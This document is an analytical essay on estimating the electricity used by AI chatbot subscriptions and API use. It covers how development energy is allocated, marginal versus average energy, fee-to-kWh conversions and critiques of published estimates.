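These estimates spread the electricity used by idle machines evenly over all queries, which is a convention. One could instead assign it to people who use the service at the busiest hour, because the operator keeps the extra machines for them. Subscribers who work at night would then have a smaller share. For customers who reserve chips by the hour, Llopis-Garcia drops the uplift and assigns them the electricity for every hour they reserve, used or not.

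### From the average user to the subscriber

Dividing the 1.9 GW equally among all users gives a subscriber the same share as an occasional free user. Other ways of dividing it give very different shares. The table uses 900 million weekly users, 50 million of them consumer subscribers, and leaves out the corrections for average draw and cooling.

| Rule | One subscriber's share a month |
|---|---|
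| Equal shares for all users | 1.5 kWh |
| By messages, if subscribers send three times as many as free users | 4.2 kWh |
| By messages, if subscribers send ten times as many | 10 kWh |
| Equal shares for subscribers, nothing for free users | 28 kWh |

The last rule makes little sense for electricity, because free users' questions run on the same kind of machines, though it might make sense for dividing costs, since subscribers pay for much of the service. Dividing by messages is better, but it still assigns every subscriber a share of the electricity used by developers' traffic and other people's agents. Dividing by tokens would be better still, but OpenAI doesn't publish token counts by plan.

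About half of each of these shares is electricity for research and training, so none of them is an estimate of what a subscriber's own chats use. It isn't obvious that any of the electricity for research and training should be counted as a subscriber's.

### Spreading out the final training run

The narrowest way to count training includes only the final run, which produced the released model, and spreads its energy over everything the model does in its lifetime. Epoch AI estimated in early 2025 that training a model like GPT-4o drew 20 to 25 megawatts for about three months. That is roughly 49 GWh, or 0.16 kWh for each of the 300 million people then using ChatGPT. Spread over a year of service, this comes to 14 Wh per user per month. Those users each sent about 100 messages a month, which used 30 Wh at 0.3 Wh per message, so training added nearly half as much again.

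Llopis-Garcia divides training emissions among tokens instead of users. Meta has disclosed the training emissions of its Llama 3.1 models, including 8,930 tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent for the largest. He assumes that a model stays in service for 12 months and handles 1.9 trillion tokens a day, the rate OpenAI gave for GPT-5-Codex. Over 695 trillion tokens, the largest model's training emissions come to 13 grams of carbon dioxide equivalent per million tokens, only about 9% of its total footprint.

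The two results differ partly because the training runs used different amounts of electricity. At the average carbon intensity of American electricity, Meta's 8,930 tonnes correspond to about 23 GWh, half of Epoch AI's figure.

The number of tokens is a weaker input because it comes from a single disclosure about the first three weeks of a very popular coding model, and Llopis-Garcia applies it to models from another company. He acknowledges that the largest Llama doesn't reach that volume. If a model served a tenth as many tokens, training would rise from 9% of its footprint to about half.

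In a worked example in *Estimating GHG Emissions from AI Use*, training makes up 32% to 56% of a company's AI footprint, depending on how many tokens the model is assumed to serve in its lifetime. According to the framework, there is no standard convention for dividing training emissions among users.

### Adding the rest of development

Final training runs are a small part of what companies spend on developing models. Epoch AI, which Llopis-Garcia cites, estimates that they account for 9.6% of research and development computing at OpenAI and 22.6% at the Chinese company MiniMax. The rest goes to experiments, failed attempts and models that are never released.

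To include all development energy, Llopis-Garcia multiplies the energy of serving by a ratio, for which he found three candidates. A Google study from 2022 implies 0.67 units of development energy for each unit of serving, the Sustainable AI Group uses 1.5, and Epoch AI's reconstruction of OpenAI's 2024 spending gives 2.5. Only Google's ratio is based on energy. The other two are based on money or capacity and are used as if they measured energy. For a mid-sized model, counting all development instead of only the final training run gives 1.5 to 2.9 times his central factor. He reports this separately and doesn't add it to the factor.

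Epoch AI reports an even split for OpenAI in 2025, which implies a ratio of development to use of about 1, down from 2.5 a year earlier. A subscriber's "share of development" can fall by more than half in a year even if neither the subscriber's use nor the model's efficiency changes.

Timing also matters, because research done this year mostly benefits the users of future models. If the ratio of research to inference was 2.5 in 2024, OpenAI devoted about 0.43 of its 0.6 GW to research at the end of that year. Dividing that by the roughly 0.95 GW used for inference in late 2025 gives a ratio of 0.45, instead of the 1 obtained by using research from the same year. When a company triples its computing power every year, the choice of year affects the result as much as the decision to count research.

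Ostrovsky's Epoch AI overview gives a figure of 0.6 Wh for a 100-word message to a free chatbot, including development, but doesn't give development's share. If that share is half, as in OpenAI's 2025 split, the answer itself takes 0.3 Wh, which would agree with Epoch AI's earlier estimate. The 0.6 Wh figure is probably too low for many subscribers because free chatbots do little reasoning.

The table below applies each approach to the regular month of 900 messages from the previous section. The middle two rows convert Llopis-Garcia's carbon figures into approximate electricity use.

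| What the estimate counts | Regular month |
|---|---|
| Serving only, at 0.73 Wh per message | 0.66 kWh |
| Serving and the final training run | 0.70 kWh |
| Serving and all development | 1.0 to 2.0 kWh |
| Epoch AI's 0.6 Wh per message, development included | 0.54 kWh |

The last row is lower than the first because it assumes a simpler message, not because development uses no electricity. For a chat user, even 2 kWh is only about 0.2% of an American household's monthly electricity. The choice matters more for heavy agent users, whose 90 kWh might become 140 to 260 kWh.

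### What one more subscriber adds

All of these figures are averages, or shares of a total. They are suited to dividing a company's electricity among its customers so that the parts add up to the whole. Someone deciding whether to subscribe instead needs to know the marginal energy, which is how much more electricity the world uses if they subscribe.

A finished model doesn't wear out with use, so, as Epoch AI points out, training has no effect on the marginal energy of using it. The subscriber's share of the final training run may be 5% or 50% of the total, but cancelling the subscription wouldn't save any of that electricity.

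Network equipment works in much the same way. In *Data center energy and AI in 2025*, Mytton notes that its electricity use depends on the number of ports on the devices, not on how much data passes through them, and he calls linking electricity use to data volume a common error. Dividing a network's electricity by its traffic gives an average per gigabyte, but sending one gigabyte less wouldn't save that amount.

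Servers fall in between. If power rises in a straight line with load, the server in Oviedo and colleagues' study draws about 9.2 kW at 75% load, including the 2.7 kW it draws when idle. That averages 0.122 kW per percentage point of load, but each extra point adds only 0.086 kW, 70% as much. If spare servers and network equipment draw the same power regardless of load, the regular month adds about 0.4 kWh instead of 0.66.

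The extra electricity used because of a new subscriber could even be close to zero for a while. Friar calls computing power the scarcest resource in AI. When every machine is busy, the new subscriber's questions may replace somebody else's, or an experiment, leaving the data centre's power use unchanged.

Over a year or two, however, a company that gains a million subscribers will install more servers for them, including spares, and the marginal energy per subscriber will rise back towards 0.66 kWh, or possibly above it. Friar describes a cycle in which adoption brings in revenue and revenue pays for more computing power, about half of which has lately gone to research. By that account, a new subscription leads to more development through its fee, regardless of how many messages the subscriber sends.

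## What a monthly subscription price can say about electricity

The simplest way to estimate electricity use from a subscription is to divide the monthly fee by the price of electricity. At $0.10 per kWh, $20 buys 200 kWh. That would run an average American household for a week, and it is about 300 times the 0.66 kWh used in the regular chat month described earlier. The conversion assumes that the company spends the whole fee on electricity and nothing on chips, buildings, staff or research. The 200 kWh is therefore best read as a break-even point, the monthly use at which electricity alone would cost as much as the subscription.

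Global Footprint Network printed a chatbot reply that makes the same conversion. At Altman's 0.34 Wh per query, 200 kWh covers about 588,000 queries a month, or nearly 20,000 a day. Even at the old figure of 2.9 Wh, it covers about 69,000 a month. The reply is correct that electricity for normal use almost certainly costs less than the fee.

Heavier tasks reach the break-even point much sooner. The table uses the energy values from earlier sections.

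| Task | Energy each | Number that uses 200 kWh | Per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short question | 0.34 Wh | 588,000 | 19,600 |
| Ordinary message, mean | 0.73 Wh | 274,000 | 9,100 |
| Long reasoning answer | 10 Wh | 20,000 | 670 |
| Research report | 100 Wh | 2,000 | 67 |
| Heavy agent prompt | 150 Wh | 1,333 | 44 |

Nobody types 588,000 questions in a month, but Hausfather, the climate scientist who analysed his own coding-agent logs, averaged about 20 agent prompts a day, nearly half the number in the last row.

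### Global Footprint Network's 2 kWh a month

For a study called *Prepared for the Predictable?*, Global Footprint Network used four older, free AI models, one after another, over two months of research. Its *The Electricity Footprint of our Study* estimates that this took less than 8 kWh in total, about what a refrigerator uses in six days. Global Footprint Network did not base the estimate on the subscription price.

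The organisation asked Google's Gemini for the figures behind its estimate. According to Gemini, an average user of a $20 plan uses 0.1 to 1.5 kWh a month, and a heavy user or programmer uses 2 to more than 15 kWh. The researchers thought their own use was modest and probably below a heavy user's, so they assumed less than 2 kWh a month. They counted 4 kWh for two months and doubled it to 8 kWh to include training.

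Gemini's range doesn't follow from the assumptions in its answer. At 0.24 to 0.34 Wh each, 20 to 50 prompts a day use 0.14 to 0.51 kWh in 30 days, not 1.5 kWh. The answer cited a blog post from EcoFlow, which sells portable batteries, and a page on the Earth Day website.

The organisation asked several language models to check the result, and wrote that the answers generally supported the 2 kWh baseline. This support is weak because the printed question already contained Gemini's per-query figures, and the reply relied on the same published numbers from Google and Altman. The question also omitted the number of prompts the researchers had sent and the length of their documents, which matter most to the estimate.

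The doubling is easier to defend. It matches OpenAI's roughly even split of computing power between development and use in 2025, if "training" means all development and not just the final training run.

The estimate of less than 2 kWh a month may well be right. Two kWh would cover about 2,700 ordinary messages or 200 long reasoning answers, but only fifty documents of 100,000 tokens at Epoch AI's early-2025 estimate of 40 Wh each, so a project that involved a lot of reading could have exceeded it. The organisation says it isn't sure the assessment is accurate, acknowledges that de Vries and Hausfather arrived at higher figures, and asks readers for corrections.

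Since the researchers used free models, converting their subscription price into electricity would give zero.

### A formula for the part of the fee that buys electricity

A better conversion from price to energy removes everything the fee pays for besides electricity:

*energy = price × share left after tax and store fees × serving cost per dollar of that revenue × electricity share ÷ electricity price*

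Suppose that 85% of a $20 monthly fee, or $17, reaches the company. If the company spends half of that on computing to answer queries, its serving cost is $8.50. If electricity's share of the serving cost is 10%, the company spends $0.85 on electricity, which buys 10.6 kWh at $0.08 per kWh.

All of these inputs are illustrative. The table varies two of them and keeps the others fixed.

| Serving cost per dollar of revenue | Electricity share 3% | Electricity share 10% | Electricity share 15% |
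|---|---|---|---|
| $0.05 | 0.3 kWh | 1.1 kWh | 1.6 kWh |
| $0.50 | 3.2 kWh | 10.6 kWh | 15.9 kWh |
| $3.00 | 19 kWh | 64 kWh | 96 kWh |

The highest result is 300 times the lowest, so the formula is of little use without evidence for its inputs. There is reasonable evidence for the electricity share and some for the serving cost.

The 85% is a guess, and the actual share depends on where and how the subscriber pays. If the price includes 20% sales tax and an app store keeps 30% of the rest, only 58% reaches the company. If the subscriber pays by card on the company's website in a place with no sales tax, the company might receive nearly all of the fee. These differences could change the result, but by less than a factor of two.

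### Electricity's share of computing costs

The best evidence on the electricity share comes from a cost model by Epoch AI. It describes a typical American data centre with one gigawatt of computing equipment, owned and run by a large cloud company and using Nvidia's GB200 servers. The total cost is $8.5 million a year per megawatt, with the purchase of servers and buildings spread over their working lives. Epoch AI assumes that the equipment draws 71% of its maximum power on average, that the PUE is 1.14, and that electricity costs 8.34 cents per kWh. This electricity price is an average of industrial rates in American states, weighted by the number of data centre projects in each.

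With these inputs, each megawatt of equipment uses about 7,090 MWh a year (8,760 hours × 0.71 × 1.14). That electricity costs $591,000, or 7% of the total.

The working life of the servers affects this share more than most other assumptions. If they last three years, Epoch AI's total rises to about $13 million per megawatt and the electricity share falls to 4.5%. If they last seven years, the total is $7 million and the share is 8.4%. All of these shares are below the illustrative 10% and fit Ostrovsky's observation that energy costs are small relative to hardware costs, so operators who can afford the chips can probably afford the power.

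Varying the electricity share and the electricity price separately in the formula can be misleading, because the share depends on the price. If the price of electricity doubled, the data centre would use just as much electricity, and the share would rise from 7% to 13%. Doubling the price in the formula while leaving the share at 7% would wrongly halve the estimated energy. Replacing both factors with a single one, the electricity used per dollar of computing cost, is safer. In Epoch AI's model this is 0.83 kWh per dollar, and it falls only to 0.78 if the electricity price doubles.

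The model describes a company that owns its data centre, but OpenAI has rented most of its computing power. It reportedly spent $16.3 billion on cloud computing in 2025, which allows a rough check. Its computing power grew from 0.6 to 1.9 GW during the year, so it averaged about 1.1 GW if it grew at a steady percentage rate. Epoch AI's values for average power draw and PUE imply that OpenAI used about 8 TWh (8 billion kWh), or 0.5 kWh per dollar of cloud spending.

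That is lower than 0.83, as expected when the rent includes the cloud company's profit. Older servers may also explain part of the gap. At 8.34 cents per kWh, the lower figure corresponds to an electricity share of about 4%. A range of 0.5 to 0.8 kWh per dollar of computing therefore seems reasonable, and is much narrower than the range for the serving cost.

### The cost of serving a dollar of revenue

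In an analysis of whether AI companies can become profitable, Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had $6 billion in revenue between August and December 2025 and spent $4 billion on computing for inference, or 67 cents per dollar of revenue. Staff cost another $1 billion.

The 67 cents is really an estimate for the whole of 2025. Epoch AI started from public estimates of the year's spending on inference and assigned these months a part of it in proportion to their revenue, so a change in the ratio during the year wouldn't show up. It is still the best available figure for OpenAI. For a $20 subscription, it gives:

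*$20 × 0.85 × 0.67 × 0.5 to 0.83 kWh per dollar = 5.7 to 9.4 kWh*

This figure is close to the illustrative 10.6 kWh only because the illustrative serving cost was too low and the electricity share was too high, and these errors partly cancel out.

Anthropic's accounts show how quickly the serving cost can change. Its prospectus for selling shares to the public compares its revenue with its spending on computing. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) reports that the company took in 67 cents for every dollar it spent on computing in the last quarter of 2025. In the second quarter of 2026, it took in $11.6 billion, about 2.07 times the $5.6 billion it spent on computing. Sacra, a research firm, puts computing spending at $9.9 billion in the third quarter, when revenue was 1.72 times that amount. The table applies these ratios to a $20 plan, assuming that 85% of the fee reaches the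 company and that each dollar of computing corresponds to 0.83 kWh.

| Quarter | Computing cost per dollar of revenue | Result for a $20 fee |
|---|---|---|
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | $1.49 | 21 kWh |
| Second quarter of 2026 | $0.48 | 6.8 kWh |
| Third quarter of 2026 | $0.58 | 8.2 kWh |

The estimate fell by two-thirds in six months, mostly because Anthropic's revenue had grown much faster than its spending on computing. There is no reason to think that an ordinary Claude subscriber's electricity use fell as much.

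The small rise in the third quarter is also misleading. According to Sacra, Anthropic attributed its lower margin mainly to $5 billion of short-term computing at higher prices. A company that pays more for the same chips uses less electricity per dollar, so a fixed 0.83 kWh per dollar overestimates the electricity used.

Sacra also warns that Anthropic's computing costs include spending on things other than serving customers. Some of the kilowatt-hours in the table were therefore used for research, and that share could vary from quarter to quarter.

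Comparing the two companies is harder still because their revenue figures don't cover the same things. When a cloud company sells access to Claude, Anthropic counts the sale as its own revenue. *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (Dina, 2026) explains that OpenAI records only the part it receives from some of its sales through partners. If both companies had the same customers and servers, Anthropic would report more revenue, and the formula would assign its subscribers less electricity.

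### Losses, research and staff

OpenAI's revenue, including subscription fees, did not cover its costs in the third quarter of 2026. The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter* first reported the $10 billion revenue figure, citing a person familiar with the matter. Dina recounts that documents seen by *The Wall Street Journal* show an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion, up from $10.1 billion in the second quarter. The adjusted loss excludes $2.6 billion of share-based pay, according to 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026), a Chinese news report on the same documents.

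Adding the loss to the revenue gives costs of about $20.9 billion, or $2.09 for every dollar of revenue. OpenAI covered the difference with money from investors or money it already had, so a calculation that starts from the subscription price can miss part of the electricity. Using the real serving cost fixes this, because the ratio can be greater than one.

The $2.09 is more useful as an upper limit on the serving cost than as an estimate of it, because it also covers research, salaries and marketing. If OpenAI had spent all of it on computing, $20 of subscription revenue would correspond to about 30 kWh. The true average across the company's revenue must be well below that.

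Consumer subscriptions may differ from this average. OpenAI now makes most of its revenue from businesses, according to *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* (Landymore, 2026). If the consumer side accounts for most of the losses, its computing cost per dollar of revenue is higher than the company's average. OpenAI hasn't published separate figures for consumers and businesses.

### Subscribers also pay for free users

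With the figures for OpenAI, the formula gives 6 to 9 kWh, around ten times the regular month's 0.66 kWh. This is probably mainly because the $4 billion for inference covers everyone who uses OpenAI's models, including people who pay nothing. Ostrovsky writes that more than 90% of American AI users rely on free chatbots.

User numbers from early 2026 can help correct for this. At that time, 50 million of ChatGPT's 900 million weekly users were consumer subscribers. If a subscriber sends three times as many messages as a free user, subscribers send 15% of all messages. If they send ten times as many, they send 37%. Multiplying the 5.7 to 9.4 kWh by these shares gives 0.9 to 3.5 kWh for a subscriber's own use.

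This range is much closer to the bottom-up estimates, but it assumes that all inference was for ChatGPT messages of similar size, which ignores developers and business customers. It also depends on the ratio of subscribers' messages to free users' messages, which OpenAI doesn't publish. Anyone who knew how many messages subscribers send could multiply that number by the energy per message and wouldn't need the price.

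Advertising weakens the link between subscriptions and free use. OpenAI introduced ads in February 2026, and TechRadar's *ChatGPT may be free to use* reports that they appear to free users and to subscribers on the $8 Go plan. In August, OpenAI said ads were on track to bring in $1 billion a year, as Landymore notes. That is about 2% of its annualised revenue of $50 billion. If ad revenue grows, advertisers will pay for more of the free users' electricity, and a Go subscriber's fee will cover less of the cost of serving that subscriber.

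### One price for very different amounts of use

Even a perfectly accurate average wouldn't show how much electricity an individual subscriber uses, because a flat fee doesn't change with use. The table compares the electricity cost of the four example months from earlier with a $20 fee, using Epoch AI's price of 8.34 cents per kWh.

| Month | Electricity | Cost of the electricity | Share of a $20 fee |
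|---|---|---|---|
| Light | 0.009 kWh | Less than 0.1 cents | 0.004% |
| Regular | 0.66 kWh | 5.5 cents | 0.3% |
| Heavy chat | 5.1 kWh | 43 cents | 2% |
| Coding agent | 90 kWh | $7.51 | 38% |

The formula gives the same result for all four people. An estimate of 9.4 kWh is about 1,000 times what the light user actually uses and about a tenth of what the coding-agent user does.

The month of coding-agent use might exceed what a $20 plan allows, because companies limit how much each subscriber can use. These limits narrow the range of electricity use somewhat, but the price still doesn't determine how much electricity a subscriber uses, because a company can change the limit without changing the price, and the limit restrains only the subscribers who reach it.

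The formula has similar problems when used to compare plans. ChatGPT's consumer plans cost $8, $20 or $200 a month. If the other inputs stay the same, the formula assigns ten times as much electricity to the $200 Pro plan as to the $20 Plus plan. But a subscriber who upgrades for a better model and keeps asking the same number of questions won't use ten times as much. The increase will depend on the model and on how much reasoning it does.

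Regional prices have the same effect. If a company charged $5 a month in one country and $20 in another for the same plan, an estimate based on price would show a fourfold difference in electricity use between two people with identical habits. The electricity they use depends on the data centre's location and efficiency, which may have nothing to do with the subscriber's country.

Price is an even poorer guide to electricity use when a chatbot is sold as part of a bundle, because the chatbot has no price of its own. When an office suite or cloud storage plan includes an AI assistant, someone has to decide how much of the fee to assign to the assistant. One could use the price difference between plans with and without it, if both exist, but that reflects what customers will pay for the feature rather than how much electricity it uses. An estimate based on that difference would assign electricity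 use even to a subscriber who never opens the assistant.

### Can the electricity cost more than the subscription?

The 200 kWh is a break-even point that changes with the price of electricity. At Epoch AI's 8.34 cents per kWh, $20 buys 240 kWh, while at the average American commercial rate of 13.63 cents, it buys 147 kWh. None of these amounts is a physical limit on what one subscriber can use, since a company can let one person use far more and cover the cost with other people's fees or investors' money.

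If electricity is 7% of the computing cost, the electricity costs more than the subscription only when the computing costs more than about 14 times the subscription. For a $20 plan, that is $287 of computing in a month. The provider can therefore lose a lot of money on a subscriber long before the electricity alone costs as much as the subscription.

In January 2025, Altman said that OpenAI was losing money on its $200 Pro plan because subscribers used it more than expected, according to the reply printed by Global Footprint Network. If he meant that computing for the average Pro subscriber cost at least $200 a month, that subscriber used at least roughly 100 to 170 kWh a month, at 0.5 to 0.83 kWh per dollar. If the computing cost exactly $200, the electricity would have accounted for about $8 to $14 of it. Altman's statement can't support a more exact estimate because he didn't say how large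 the loss was or which costs he counted.

In 2026, several news sites reported that $200 plans could provide thousands of dollars' worth of computing. These reports all relied on one test by the research firm SemiAnalysis. According to TechSpot, the firm ran long coding and agent tasks on OpenAI's and Anthropic's plans until it reached the weekly limits, then calculated what the same use would have cost at API list prices. The total was as much as $14,000 a month for the most expensive ChatGPT plan and roughly $8,000 for the most expensive Claude plan, both of which cost $200.

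According to Tom's Guide's *'The math doesn't work'*, the rule of thumb had been that such plans had a maximum of about $2,000. ChatGPT's maximum was seven times that, at the same subscription price.

However, the $14,000 is based on list prices, so it doesn't measure what OpenAI spends. List prices cover the cost of serving, the company's profit margin and perhaps part of its research. The electricity alone would exceed the $200 fee only if the computing cost more than about $2,900, which is 21% of the ChatGPT plan's list-price value or 36% of the Claude plan's.

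According to SmarterX, an AI training company, a SemiAnalysis chart shows a return of -900% for Anthropic when a subscriber uses everything its top-tier Max plan allows. If this is the loss as a percentage of the fee, Anthropic loses $1,800 on a $200 plan, and serving the subscriber costs $2,000, a quarter of the usage's value at list prices. The table assumes the same ratio for ChatGPT.

| Plan used to its limit | Value at list prices | Cost of computing | Electricity at 0.83 kWh per dollar | Cost of the electricity |
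|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Max, $200 | $8,000 | $2,000 | 1,700 kWh | $139 |
| ChatGPT Pro, $200 | $14,000 | $3,500 | 2,900 kWh | $243 |

On these assumptions, the electricity for a fully used ChatGPT Pro plan would cost more than the subscription, and the subscriber would account for over three times as much electricity as an average American household. At OpenAI's 0.5 kWh per dollar, the electricity would instead cost about $146, less than the fee. It's unclear from this evidence whether the electricity for any existing plan can cost more than the fee, but the amounts are close enough that it's too strong to say the fee always covers the electricity.

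To reach the limits, as SemiAnalysis set out to do, a subscriber has to run long jobs week after week, and few are likely to. On the same chart, according to SmarterX, a Max subscriber who uses only 5% of the allowance is pure profit. If costs rise in proportion to use, serving that subscriber costs $100 a month, and the company breaks even at 10% of the allowance. Light users can therefore pay for heavy ones. But if nine subscribers use 5% and a tenth uses everything, their average computing cost is $290 each, more than the $200 price, and the company needs either more light users or outside money.

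At the same $200 price, the computing in this example uses about 80 kWh for a subscriber who uses 5% of the limit and 1,700 kWh for one who reaches it.

### BestBrokers' comparison of revenue and electricity

In a March 2026 report reprinted in Electronics Media's *AI's Power Demand*, the financial research platform BestBrokers estimates that OpenAI spends $3.019 billion a year on electricity to answer ChatGPT users' questions. It puts ChatGPT's total subscription revenue at $15.8 billion, more than five times as much.

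BestBrokers estimated the electricity bill by assuming that 900 million weekly users send 25 prompts each per week, or 3.2 billion a day in total. It multiplied these by 18.9 Wh per prompt, the University of Rhode Island's average for GPT-5, which gives 22.15 TWh a year. It then multiplied that by the commercial rate of 13.63 cents per kWh.

The result depends mainly on the energy per query, which BestBrokers set at 18.9 Wh. That figure is an estimate for 1,000-token answers, but BestBrokers applied it to every message, including short ones from free users. In the table, only the energy per query changes from the original calculation.

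| Energy per query | Source | Electricity a year | Electricity bill | Share of subscription revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.34 Wh | Altman's average | 0.40 TWh | $54 million | 0.3% |
| 0.73 Wh | Oviedo and colleagues, ordinary queries | 0.86 TWh | $117 million | 0.7% |
| 1.7 Wh | Oviedo and colleagues, a tenth of them long | 2.0 TWh | $272 million | 1.7% |
| 18.9 Wh | Rhode Island, GPT-5 | 22.15 TWh | $3,019 million | 19% |

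The bill at 18.9 Wh is 56 times the bill at Altman's figure. No plausible change to the electricity price or the number of subscribers would affect the bill as much.

OpenAI's own power figures are good evidence against the highest estimate of 22.15 TWh a year, which is an average of 2.5 GW. OpenAI had about 1.9 GW of computing power at the end of 2025, and it used roughly half of its computing power that year for research. Even allowing for cooling and for new data centres in early 2026, ChatGPT's answers can't have used an average of 2.5 GW. These figures don't rule out a few watt-hours per message, and the earlier top-down estimate allowed for up to 4 or 5 Wh.

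BestBrokers had published a similar comparison a few months earlier. ScandAsia's *ChatGPT uses energy similar to half of Denmark’s annual electricity consumption* lists its inputs as 810 million weekly users, 22 questions each per week and the same 18.9 Wh per query. The electricity bill was $2.42 billion, and ITEdgeNews (2026) reports estimated subscription revenue of $11.46 billion. Electricity is about a fifth of revenue in both versions. Both used the same energy per query and similar assumptions about prices, so their agreement isn't independent confirmation.

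The revenue side of the March report is uncertain too, and contains what looks like a mistake. OpenAI had disclosed the total of around 50 million subscribers, but BestBrokers had to guess how many were on each plan:

| Plan | Assumed subscribers | Monthly price | Monthly revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go | 8 million | $8 | $64 million |
| Plus | 32 million | $20 | $640 million |
| Pro | 2.5 million | $200 | $500 million |
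| Business | 4.5 million | $25 | $112.5 million |
| Enterprise | 3 million | Up to $60 | Up to $180 million |

The first four rows add up to $1.3165 billion a month, which is exactly the $15.798 billion a year that BestBrokers reports. The total therefore seems to leave out Enterprise subscribers, who would raise it to as much as $18 billion. The guess about the number of Pro subscribers affects the total even more. BestBrokers assigns Pro 5% of subscribers but 38% of the reported revenue, so halving the number of Pro subscribers would lower the total by $3 billion.

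The report also gives an electricity cost of $0.0033 per query, but dividing its bill by its own count of 1.17 trillion queries gives $0.0026. Dividing the new bill by the older count of 2.5 billion queries a day gives the higher figure.

Subscription revenue still exceeds ChatGPT's electricity bill, even with an energy figure that is far too high. But that is little evidence that the business makes money. ITEdgeNews presents the earlier comparison as a sign of the subscription model's "profitability potential", and *ChatGPT's 900 million weekly users handle billions of daily queries* (Panda, 2026) repeats the later claim that less than three months of subscriptions would pay the annual electricity bill. In the third quarter of 2026, OpenAI's adjusted operating loss was more than three times BestBrokers' inflated estimate for a whole year of electricity.

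## Using per-token prices to infer energy

API list prices, which AI companies charge developers per token, look like a better guide to electricity than a flat fee, because the bill grows with use. They also differ by model and by type of token, as energy does. Anthropic's *Claude Model Pricing* gives these prices per million tokens for one generation of its models:

| Model | Uncached input | Cached input | Output |
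|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | $5.00 | $0.50 | $25.00 |
| Sonnet 4.5 | $3.00 | $0.30 | $15.00 |
| Haiku 4.5 | $1.00 | $0.10 | $5.00 |

For all three models, an output token costs five times as much as an uncached input token, and a cached token costs a tenth as much as an uncached one. If energy followed the same ratios, one good energy estimate would be enough to convert any bill into kilowatt-hours.

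### Couch's calculation

Couch (2026), in *Electricity use of AI coding agents*, used prices in this way to estimate the electricity behind his own work with Claude Code. He started from Epoch AI's estimate that GPT-4o uses 2.5 Wh to read about 10,000 tokens and write about 530. That total doesn't show how much energy went to each type of token, so he assumed that an output token uses five times as much energy as an input token because Anthropic charges five times as much for it:

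*input energy = 2.5 Wh ÷ (0.01 + 5 × 0.00053) ≈ 198 Wh per million tokens*

The numbers in brackets are token counts in millions. Five times the result gives about 990 Wh per million output tokens.

Couch's sessions often reach the models' limit of 200,000 tokens, so he repeated the calculation with Epoch AI's estimate of 40 Wh for a 100,000-token input. This gave 390 Wh per million input tokens and 1,950 Wh per million output tokens, which he used as deliberately pessimistic values. He set cached tokens at a tenth of the input value, or 39 Wh per million. For tokens stored in the cache for the first time, he used 490 Wh per million, because Anthropic charges 25% extra for them.

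His median session processed 592,000 tokens over 24 requests (5 typed messages and 19 tool results), and he estimates it used 41 Wh. On a median day, he ran two or three agents at once for a few hours, which used 1,300 Wh and tokens worth $15 to $20 at list prices.

Couch calls the calculation "napkin math" and the assumption about prices "pretty silly". Oddly, he used Anthropic's prices to divide an OpenAI model's energy between input and output tokens. At launch, GPT-4o's output tokens cost only three times as much as its input tokens. Using that ratio would lower his output value from 1,950 to about 1,180 Wh, but it would hardly change the total for an agent that mostly rereads cached text.

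### Energy per dollar

Couch makes energy proportional to price. A million uncached input tokens on Opus 4.5 use 390 Wh and cost $5, which is 78 Wh per dollar, and cached and output tokens have the same ratio. Multiplying an Opus 4.5 bill in dollars by 78 therefore gives the same number of watt-hours as calculating the energy from the logged token counts.

The result depends instead on which of Epoch AI's queries one starts from. Each query in the table has about 530 output tokens.

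| Input | Epoch AI's estimate | Cost at Opus 4.5 prices | Energy per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| 130 tokens | 0.3 Wh | 1.4 cents | 22 Wh |
| 10,000 tokens | 2.5 Wh | 6.3 cents | 40 Wh |
| 100,000 tokens | 40 Wh | 51 cents | 78 Wh |

The last column rises by a factor of 3.6 because Anthropic charges the same price per token for long and short texts, while the estimated energy per token grows with length. The column would be constant if price were proportional to energy.

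Josh You, who wrote the Epoch AI estimate, suggested checking Couch's figures against Anthropic's size. Couch's typical day of about $17.50 and 1,300 Wh works out at roughly 75 Wh per dollar. At that rate, annual revenue of about $10 billion implies that Anthropic's inference drew an average of 85 megawatts. Anthropic had more than a gigawatt of data-centre capacity, and Josh You estimated that inference took more than 8% of it, or over 80 megawatts.

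The two numbers are close, but You's 80 megawatts is a lower limit. The actual power draw could be anywhere from 80 megawatts to the full gigawatt, which corresponds to 70 to 880 Wh per dollar. Couch's result is at the bottom of that range, and he notes that it could be too low because subscribers may get more tokens for their money than API customers do.

At $0.10 per kWh, 75 Wh per dollar of API spending costs three-quarters of a cent, so electricity would be less than 1% of the list price. Spending $20 on the API would use 1.5 kWh and buy about 2,000 messages on Opus 4.5, each with 500 input tokens and 300 output tokens. At the table's value for short queries, the same messages would use only 0.4 kWh.

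The 1.5 kWh figure doesn't apply to a $20 subscription, because a flat fee doesn't buy a fixed number of tokens. Stoner, a Claude Code user, reports using tokens worth $5,521 at API prices on a $100-a-month plan. At 75 Wh per dollar, the fee converts to 7.5 kWh and the tokens to 414 kWh.

Multiplying the list value of the tokens by 75 Wh avoids this problem, but anyone who can work out that value already has the token counts and can apply energy values to them directly.

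### Price ratios and energy ratios

The five-to-one price ratio between output and input tokens is plausible as an energy ratio, but estimates range from below 2 to about 15. Llopis-Garcia takes his ratio from an ML.ENERGY experiment that ran prefill and decode on separate chips. An output token used between 3.3 and 6 times as much energy as an input token, depending on how one reads the results. A model with 70 billion parameters gave a ratio below 2, but he sets that result aside because he attributes it to how the researchers deployed the model. Couch cites an analysis of SemiAnalysis data that put the ratio at about 15 for inputs of a few thousand tokens.

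| Comparison | List price | Llopis-Garcia's central energy ratio | His range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output to uncached input | 5 to 1 | 3.3 to 1 | 2.5 to 10 |
| Output to cached input | 50 to 1 | 20 to 1 | 10 to 50 |

There is much less evidence for cached tokens, because nobody has published a measurement of the energy needed to read one. Llopis-Garcia uses the price ratio as a lower limit on that energy. Indirect physical evidence suggests that reading a cached token takes 0.061 to 0.15 times as much energy as generating an output token, or three to seven times what the price implies. This difference matters little for a short chat but more for an agent, because cached tokens make up about 95% of an agent's log.

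For the chat message and agent step compared in an earlier section, Opus 4.5 prices correctly rank the step higher but understate the difference in energy use. The step costs 9 times as much as the message (9 cents versus 1 cent), but uses 18 times as much energy according to the physical token weights.

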